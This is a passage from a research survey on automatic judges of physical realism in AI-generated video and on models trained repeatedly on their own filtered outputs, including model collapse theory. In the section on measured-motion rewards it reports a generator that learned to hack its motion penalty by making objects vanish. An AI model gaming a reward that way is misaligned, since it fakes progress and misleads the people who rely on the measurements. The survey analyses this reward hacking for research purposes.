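The frames may contain more information than these judges use. *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven et al., 2026) measured geometric properties of the representations that image encoders produce for successive frames. These measurements detected physical violations with scores of 98.3% and 93.3% on two tests where GPT-4o and Gemini were near chance. Using them to choose among videos from the generator MAGI-1 raised the generator's score on a physics benchmark from 50.0% to 64.5%. The failing judges may use different encoders, so these results don't prove that the judges had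 the information and failed to use it.

Measurements designed for particular physical laws also do well. *RoboProbe* (2026) tested five of them on 761 generated robot videos that people had labeled. Given a flawed video and a sound one, each measurement identified the flawed one more than 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. All five outperformed a Gemini judge that received only the frames. Judging plausibility in general is harder. *PhysicsLENS* (2026) combined measurements with specific questions to a vision-language model and reached 72% on the same scale. *PhyGround* (2026) points out that human labels are imperfect too, because annotators also have to distinguish a video that looks plausible from one that obeys the relevant law.

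### A fixed checklist and measuring tools

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriPhy*, combine a model's judgment with measurements:

1. A language model splits the prompt into claims and chooses a check for each, before any model examines the video.
2. Qwen3-VL-30B judges claims that need interpretation, such as whether an event occurred. Other programs count objects, track them, read text or detect sounds.
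3. Fixed rules mark each claim as supported, contradicted or unknown.
4. A stronger model, gpt-5.6-sol, reexamines claims that Qwen3-VL accepted and can overrule it.

Because the checklist comes first, a convincing video cannot influence which requirements the system checks. The motion tools subtract camera movement and express distance in multiples of an object's radius, so they work without the object's real size. One prompt required a dolphin to move down and disappear. The tools measured that the dolphin moved up by 2.07 times its radius and was visible in all 121 frames.

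On 149 clips in which a person had marked 304 defects, VeriPhy found 228. The Qwen model that VeriPhy uses found 164 when it answered one yes-or-no question per claim, and 222 when it was simply asked to list the flaws in each clip. But VeriPhy also used a stronger model, which neither alternative had, and that model was responsible for 83 of the 228. If nothing else had caught those 83, VeriPhy would have found only 145. Its checklist and tools therefore have no clear advantage in finding defects. Their main benefit is that a person can trace each verdict to the frames, measurements and rules behind it.

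The results also provide little evidence about physics, because only seven of the 304 defects concerned physical motion. VeriPhy found four of those seven. The motion tools produced no usable measurement in 166 of 227 checks. Every clip contained a defect, so the test cannot show how often VeriPhy would reject a good video. Xu and colleagues also developed VeriPhy on these clips.

The planner later received 33 written lessons based on defects it had missed. It then found 375 of 502 defects in other clips, up from 340, but it still found 9 of 15 defects in physical motion.

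### Rewriting the prompt

A judge can try to improve a video by rewriting the prompt and having the generator start again. In VISTA, a system from October 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the videos and Veo 3 generates them. Do, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, describe the following loop:

1. Gemini expands the request into several prompts with details such as timing, actions, camera work and sound. Veo makes about 30 videos per round.
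2. Gemini critiques each video, then compares them in pairs in a knockout tournament. It judges every pair in both orders, using five criteria that include physical common sense.
3. Three Gemini judges examine the winner. One gives a balanced assessment, another looks for faults, and the last combines their views. Separate trios cover visuals, sound and context.
4. Gemini considers whether each fault came from the prompt or from the generator's limits, then writes new prompts.

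The table shows how often Gemini rated VISTA's video better or worse than one made directly from the user's prompt. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Type of prompt | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scene: win / loss (%) | 35.5 / 14.4 | 40.7 / 9.9 | 41.4 / 14.9 | 42.4 / 14.1 | 45.9 / 13.9 |
| Several scenes: win / loss (%) | 37.8 / 9.9 | 39.4 / 13.4 | 38.4 / 9.4 | 43.7 / 12.6 | 46.3 / 11.2 |

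Most of the lead already existed in round 1, before any critique had changed a prompt, so detailed planning and choosing among many videos contributed more than the later revisions.

The critiques had to be demanding to help. When Do and colleagues kept only the balanced judge, the win rate on single-scene prompts fell from 35.0% to 17.2% over the five rounds. Keeping only the fault-finding judge worked well on single-scene prompts but lowered the win rate on multi-scene prompts.

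The same Gemini model wrote the critiques and picked the winners in the table, so the human ratings are better evidence. Five people compared VISTA with a simpler critique-and-rewrite loop on 50 prompts and preferred VISTA 66.4% of the time. On the 25 single-scene prompts, where the simpler loop produced as many videos as VISTA, they preferred VISTA 67.2% of the time, so extra sampling doesn't explain the result. However, the raters judged overall quality, and physical common sense was not among the criteria that improved most in the automatic comparison.

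In *VQQA* (Song, Pfister and Song, March 2026), a vision-language model writes more specific questions about possible flaws in a video, scores the answers from 0 to 100, and uses the low scores to rewrite the prompt. The model then rates how well each candidate video matches the original prompt, and the highest-rated one is selected. GPT-4o or Gemini 3 Pro does the judging, and CogVideoX-5B or Veo 3.1 generates the videos.

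When Gemini judged videos generated by CogVideoX, the average score on T2V-CompBench, which tests combinations of objects, actions and attributes, rose from 41.9% to 53.5%. Most of the improvement came in the first four rounds. Scores for spatial relations and counting rose by about 14 points, but the motion score rose by only one. With Veo 3.1 as the generator, the motion score rose by 8.5 points, so the generator's ability to follow a better prompt also seems to matter.

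On VBench2, another automatic benchmark, VQQA raised CogVideoX's physics score from 38.6% to 54.3%. Generating five videos from the original prompt and keeping the one Gemini rated highest lowered the score to 31.1%. Gemini rated only how well each video matched the prompt, so there was little reason to expect the highest-rated video to have more realistic physics. VQQA used the same rating to pick its final video, which suggests that its advantage came from the revised prompts. The main results include no human ratings.

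A higher score from the judge whose feedback guided the changes is weak evidence of improvement. Xu and colleagues used VeriPhy's findings to rewrite prompts for another generator, Cosmos3-Nano. VeriPhy flagged 87 of 589 clips. Of the 65 it had rated implausible, it rated 49 plausible after the rewrite. But on a separate automatic rater's five-point scale, average physical common sense went from 3.59 to 3.58.

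The rewrites may still have helped, because the other rater may miss the relevant errors. Only 87 clips were flagged, so a half-point gain on each would raise the average by just 0.07. The random seed and any motion controls also stayed fixed, which left the rewrites little opportunity to correct the motion.

### Computing the motion before making the video

PhysLoop, from November 2026, uses a simulator to work out the motion first. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PhysLoop*, rely on GPT-6 Astra's knowledge of physics to set up and check the simulation. For a falling glass, the process works as follows:

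1. GPT-6 Astra writes down what should happen, including details the user left out, such as the height of the fall.
2. It writes a program that builds the scene, and a physics simulator computes the motion.
3. It checks the recorded positions and contacts, along with the rendered pictures, against the description.
4. A video generator, Seedance 2.5, uses the simulation as a guide and makes it look realistic.
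5. GPT-6 Astra checks the final video. If a check fails, it revises the stage responsible.

PhysLoop accepts a video or tries again based on its checks, but it has no training reward and never changes the generator's weights. The researchers have released 100,000 accepted videos as training data but leave training a generator on them to future work. When people reviewed a sample, 83% of their judgments confirmed that a video matched its physical description and preserved the simulated motion.

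The simulator is a partly external check, like running code against self-written tests. It computes the motion independently of GPT-6 Astra's predictions, but the model sets the conditions and can describe the wrong event.

People rated the videos without knowing which system had made each one. The table compares PhysLoop with Seedance alone and with the simulation before Seedance changed its appearance.

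| Measure | Seedance alone | Simulation alone | PhysLoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| New videos showing the requested event (%) | 73 | 80 | 85 |
| Votes accepting repairs to faulty videos (%) | 19.3 | 60.7 | 86.0 |
| Physical plausibility, human rating (1–5) | 3.80 | 3.94 | 4.06 |
| Visual realism, human rating (1–5) | 4.29 | 2.59 | 3.72 |
| Automatic physics score | 21.5 | 12.5 | 15.3 |

PhysLoop improved the physics but made the videos somewhat less realistic. Part of its advantage over Seedance alone on new videos may come from extra attempts, because PhysLoop could revise repeatedly while Seedance returned its first valid video. Extra attempts are less likely to explain the advantage on repairs, since the simulation did much better than Seedance without using a video generator.

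The automatic physics score ranked the three systems in almost the opposite order to the human ratings. Across all nine systems in the study, the score's correlation with human ratings of physical plausibility was about −0.35. Nine systems are too few to establish a negative relationship, but training a generator to maximize this score would be risky. Chen and colleagues suggest that such measures may favor the visual style of video generators and miss errors between sampled frames.

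### Rewarding measured motion

Another approach trains the generator on measurements of its own videos. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, started with Open-Sora, which they had fine-tuned on 50,000 simulated videos of objects falling, flying or sliding on ramps. Training then works as follows:

1. Open-Sora generates a 32-frame video.
2. A separate model, RAFT, estimates the optical flow $\phi_t$, which is how far each part of the picture moves between frames $t$ and $t+1$.
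3. A motion penalty measures how much the acceleration changes.
4. An appearance penalty compares the video's visual features with those of a simulated one.
5. Training adjusts Open-Sora to reduce the two penalties, which is equivalent to increasing a reward.

The motion penalty is

$$\left\lVert \phi_{t+1} - 2\phi_t + \phi_{t-1}\right\rVert^2.$$

For the correctly falling ball, three successive movements are 5, 15 and 25 cm, and $25 - 2\times 15 + 5 = 0$. For the ball falling at constant speed, $25 - 2\times 25 + 25$ is also 0. The result is 0 for any constant acceleration, including zero, so the formula cannot detect the error in the example or flag a ball that never moves.

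A video in which the ball vanishes may even get a lower penalty than one in which it falls correctly. The method calculates the penalty at fixed points in the picture instead of following the object. As the ball passes a point, the flow there jumps from zero to the ball's speed and back. These jumps add to the penalty even if the fall is perfect, and an empty scene has none of them.

Objects disappeared when Le and colleagues trained with only the motion penalty, yet the measured error in acceleration fell by 23.8%, compared with 8.5% for the full method. The motion-only version had therefore learned to hack the reward. Adding the appearance penalty stopped the objects from vanishing. The researchers call this penalty "mass conservation", although it compares appearance rather than measuring mass.

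The full method reduced position errors by 12.4% and velocity errors by 5.9%. It also improved motion at heights, speeds and slopes outside the training range. These are modest gains on five simple kinds of motion filmed by a fixed camera. The main experiments did not include human ratings.

### Few video models learn from their own judgments

Most of this work uses one model to generate a video and another to judge it. *PhyCo* (Narayanan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to training a generator on a model's own judgments about physics. The judge, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, answers yes-or-no questions about properties such as friction and bounce, and training adjusts the generator to make the right answers more likely. But the generator is a separate model, and the researchers first trained the judge on simulated videos with known answers, which raised its accuracy to about 85%.

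| Method | Makes the video | Judges the video | Trains the generator | Human ratings in main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA | Veo 3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | Yes |
| VQQA | CogVideoX-5B or Veo 3.1 | GPT-4o or Gemini 3 Pro | No | No |
| VeriPhy's rewriting loop | Cosmos3-Nano | Qwen3-VL, gpt-5.6-sol and measuring tools | No | No |
| PhysLoop | Simulator and Seedance 2.5 | GPT-6 Astra | No | Yes |
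| Measured-motion rewards | Open-Sora | RAFT and a video encoder | Yes | No |
| PhyCo | Cosmos-Predict2-2B | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Yes | Yes |

None of these studies tests whether a video generator can improve by training on its own judgments. A direct test would need one model that can both generate and interpret videos. Researchers could train one copy on its own judgments and another on the same videos with the judgments shuffled, then have people compare the results without knowing which copy made them. If the first copy did no better than the second, any improvement would have come from the extra training, not from the model's judgments.

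## What many rounds of training on one's own output do

A model can train on its own filtered outputs, generate new ones and repeat the process, but the gain from the first round may not continue. Suppose a model writes ten answers to a question. Four are correct, three contain arithmetic slips that its verifier catches, and three misread the question the same way the verifier does. Filtering raises accuracy from 40% to 57%. If the trained model then reproduces the filtered answers, the verifier accepts all the remaining errors in the second round, so the generation-verification gap is zero.

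In practice, a verifier catches only some of the model's errors in each round, so the gains usually shrink over time. The model's answers also become more alike, which gives the verifier fewer distinct answers to choose from. This can happen even if no single training run collapses.

### More accurate but less varied

Song and colleagues repeated the loop on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, each of which gave its own answers a written yes-or-no verdict. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size, so larger models did not improve for longer. On harder competition problems, this took about four rounds. When the 7-billion-parameter model used the one-word check instead, the gap nearly vanished after one round. That check tended to push accuracy on each question toward 0 or 100 percent immediately, while written verdicts raised accuracy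 slightly on most questions.

The researchers also found that pass@k for the 7-billion-parameter model rose from round to round for small k and fell for large k. A hypothetical test with two questions shows how both can happen. Before training, the model answers question A correctly 50% of the time and question B 10% of the time, and its verifier accepts the usual mistake on B. After training, the model answers A correctly 90% of the time and never answers B correctly.

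| Samples per question (k) | pass@k before (%) | pass@k after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 45.0 |
| 2 | 47.0 | 49.5 |
| 4 | 64.1 | 50.0 |
| 16 | 90.7 | 50.0 |

The trained model does better with one or two samples because it improved on A, but the original model does better with more samples because it still has a chance of solving B. Losing B also limits later rounds, since a filter can only select answers that the model still generates.

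Song and colleagues then changed the verifier to find out what causes the loss. When they filtered with an answer key, pass@k no longer fell for large k. When they used the stronger but imperfect Qwen-1.5 72B instead, it fell again. So repeated training on one's own output does not have to reduce variety in this way. The likely cause is training on wrong answers that the verifier accepted.

### Loops without a verifier

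Image researchers have studied a simpler loop, in which a generator trains on its own pictures and nothing judges them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez et al., 2024) compared three versions, in which each new model trained on the previous model's pictures alone, on those plus a fixed set of real pictures, or on those plus fresh real pictures. The paper concluded that without enough fresh real data in every round, either quality or variety declines, noticeably within a few rounds. It named this "model autophagy disorder", by analogy with mad cow disease. Others call it model collapse.

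Errors build up when each model learns only from the previous model's output. Suppose a model estimates a population's average from 100 real measurements with a standard deviation of 1. Its expected squared error is 0.01. If each later model uses only 100 measurements generated by the one before, every round adds another 0.01, and the twentieth model's expected squared error is 0.20. *When AI Eats Itself* (2024) describes the same linear growth in loops that use only synthetic data.

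If each model instead trains on all the data so far, including the real measurements, the newest batch counts for less each time. The $k$-th model then adds only $0.01/k^2$, and the total never exceeds 0.017. Real data can also stabilize a loop that doesn't keep old data. According to *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024), earlier work found that a model fine-tuned on a mixture of real and synthetic data need not collapse if the synthetic share is small enough.

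Even so, accumulation leaves the later models in this example slightly worse than the first. Nothing in the loop indicates whether the first estimate was too high or too low.

### Learning what to avoid

A model's deterioration can itself provide that indication. Alemohammad, Humayun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data*, trained a copy of an image generator on the generator's own pictures, which made the copy worse. They then steered the original away from the copy. The method, called SIMS, works on diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture step by step. At each step, the model computes a score, the direction of change that would make the noisy picture more probable. If $s_r$ is the original's score and $s_s$ the copy's, SIMS uses

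$$s = s_r - \omega\,(s_s - s_r),$$

where $\omega$ sets the strength of the correction. If the original's score for one pixel is 10 and the copy's is 12, then $\omega = 0.5$ gives 9. This helps if training on its own pictures exaggerates errors that the model already makes.

The researchers measured quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real pictures, so lower is better. On ImageNet pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, the original model scored 2.56, the copy 6.07 and SIMS 1.73. On three other sets of pictures, SIMS had an FID 32% to 57% lower than the original's.

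SIMS needs real data, though not verdicts on individual pictures. The researchers used FID, which compares the results with real pictures, to tune $\omega$ and the copy's training time. The bad example need not come from the model's own output. AutoGuidance, which steers away from a smaller, less trained model, reached 1.34 on the same ImageNet test, although SIMS did better on smaller ImageNet pictures. *A Frozen Pixel-Space Diffusion Model Can Guide Itself with Its Own Samples* (2026) describes a later method that leaves the generator unchanged and trains only a small added component on the generator's samples.

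Alemohammad and colleagues tested many rounds using points on a plane instead of pictures. They trained 100 models in succession, each on 1,000 real points plus synthetic points from the previous model. With 125 synthetic points, the error settled at 1.71 times its first-round level under ordinary training but stayed at about its first-round level with SIMS. With 1,000 synthetic points, it settled at 6.69 times its first-round level under ordinary training and 1.20 times with SIMS. SIMS therefore prevented deterioration completely only when the synthetic share was small. The tests of polluted training data with real pictures covered only two generations.

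### Where a fixed verifier leads

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out what happens when a verifier filters the data in every round. In their setting, a model estimates the coefficients $\theta^*$ of a linear relationship, $y = x^\top\theta^* + \text{noise}$. It first fits real data. Then it repeatedly generates data from its current estimate, discards what the verifier rejects, and fits the rest. The verifier has its own idea of the coefficients, $\theta_c$, and accepts a data point if

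$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\lVert x\rVert + \sigma_c.$$

A smaller $r$ makes the verifier stricter, and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. The proof assumes that the verifier never changes, that the true coefficients lie within a distance $r$ of $\theta_c$, that each generated point tests only one direction, and that every direction has the same number of accepted points.

Filtering synthetic data with a verifier can help at first because an estimate from a small real sample may be far off by chance. If the estimate is too high, for example, the verifier rejects more of the high points, which brings the estimate back down. Filtering also biases the estimate toward the value the verifier treats as correct. The first round improves the estimate on average if the verifier is accurate enough and enough synthetic points remain.

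Over many rounds, the bias takes over. Let $D_k$ be the expected squared distance between $\theta_c$ and the estimate after $k$ rounds. If $p$ is the number of coefficients, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise and $n_k$ the number of accepted points per direction in the next round, then

$$D_{k+1} \le \rho^2 D_k + \frac{\rho\,p\,\sigma^2}{n_k}$$

for some $\rho$ below 1. Apart from the second term, each round multiplies the squared distance by at most $\rho^2$, and the second term vanishes if the number of accepted points grows without limit. The estimate then converges to $\theta_c$, whether or not $\theta_c$ is correct.

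#### The simplest case

Suppose a model estimates the average height in a population. The true average is 170 cm and the standard deviation is 10 cm, but the model starts with an estimate of 164 cm from a small real sample. In each round, the model generates a very large number of heights around its current estimate, and a verifier accepts those between 152 and 192 cm. The average of the accepted heights becomes the new estimate.

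| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate (cm) | 164.0 | 166.1 | 167.6 | 168.6 | 170.0 | 171.5 | 172.0 |
| Error (cm) | 6.0 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The estimate moves toward 172, the midpoint of the accepted range, and passes the true value on the way. Stopping after five rounds would be best, but the model has no information showing that it should stop there. Its final estimate is still more accurate than its first, while a model that started at 171 would end up less accurate.

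The factor $\rho$ is the variance of a standard normal variable restricted to a range centered on zero, whose width equals that of the accepted range in standard deviations. (The printed proof uses half the sum of the range's ends where it should use half the difference, but the result still holds.) Here $\rho$ is 0.77. A stricter verifier that accepted only 162 to 182 cm would lower it to 0.29, so the estimate would still converge to 172 cm, but faster.

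If the verifier rejected only heights above 192 cm, the estimate would drift downward forever. Rubrics that reward added content and never penalize length may have a similar effect on writing, although the theorem does not cover them.

The verifier also needs information that the model's current estimate lacks. Suppose the model accepted every height within 20 cm of its own estimate. It would reject as many high values as low ones, and the expected estimate would stay at 164 cm no matter how many times it repeated the process.

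#### Beyond the simplest case

Yi and colleagues found similar behavior in a small generator of handwritten digits. They trained it on 500 real images and then for 40 rounds on its own images, keeping the 10% for each digit that a separate verifier rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, FID improved quickly and leveled off at 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, image quality leveled off earlier or declined, and training without a filter ruined the images. When the generator had already trained on all 60,000 images, filtering prevented collapse but brought no improvement.

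A plateau on one measure can hide a decline on another. In a related run, the verifier rewarded realism but not variety. The digits kept getting sharper, but after 10 to 15 rounds the generator became worse at accounting for the full range of real test images.

Large models do not meet all of this theory's assumptions. Language may have no single set of correct parameters, as Yi and colleagues acknowledge. Training on one problem can also improve answers to others, but the proof rules this out by using separate directions. Most importantly for self-generated feedback, the theorem assumes a fixed verifier. When a model judges its own work with the weights it is training, its standard can change too, so the theorem does not establish where the process ends.

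### Harder questions and less reliable votes

New questions could keep the loop from running out of errors to correct. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, had a model write its own. They started with two copies of the same model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. If a share $\hat p$ of the answers match the most common one, the Challenger earns

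$$1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right|,$$

minus a penalty for writing similar questions. Before the penalty, a question on which five answers agree earns 1, and one on which nine agree earns 0.2. The Solver then trains with majority-vote rewards on questions where three to seven answers agreed.

This design rewards questions on which the vote is uncertain, so a badly worded question can receive as much reward as a hard one. The table shows average scores on mathematics tests for three Qwen3 base models and the share of voted labels that Gemini judged correct.

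| Round | 0.6B score | 0.6B labels (%) | 1.7B score | 1.7B labels (%) | 4B score | 4B labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.8 | – | 32.7 | – | 42.6 | – |
| 1 | 27.4 | 70.6 | 39.2 | 69.4 | 48.1 | 71.0 |
| 2 | 27.2 | 53.4 | 39.2 | 55.2 | 48.4 | 56.2 |
| 3 | 25.1 | 50.8 | 37.0 | 52.2 | 49.1 | 48.8 |
| 4 | 25.2 | 44.0 | 38.3 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 42.2 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. The largest model peaked in the third round and then lost 2.6 points, although all three models finished well above their starting scores.

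Measured against GPT-4o's answers, the 4-billion-parameter model's label accuracy was higher but also fell, from 79% to 69% and then 63%. Harder questions probably explain part of the decline, since the first-round Solver answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's.

Label accuracy alone does not determine when performance drops. In the third round, the two smaller models lost about 2 points while the largest gained slightly, although all three had similarly accurate labels. Huang, Yu and colleagues suspect that the models lost variety or amplified their own biases, but they tested neither explanation.

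Using one model for both roles gave worse results. The model's score peaked at 47.3 after the first round and fell to 43.9 by the fourth, and its label accuracy dropped from 63% to 33% within three rounds. The researchers suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

Later work suggests that the decline need not come so soon. *MM-Zero* (2026) trained a vision-language model without outside data, and the model's average accuracy rose from 50.7% to 54.1% after three rounds and 56.6% after five. Other methods add some human data. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but gives the Challenger human-written examples and mixes human questions into the Solver's training. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) starts from a small labeled set, and the model's own labels became more accurate over three rounds even as the questions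 got harder.
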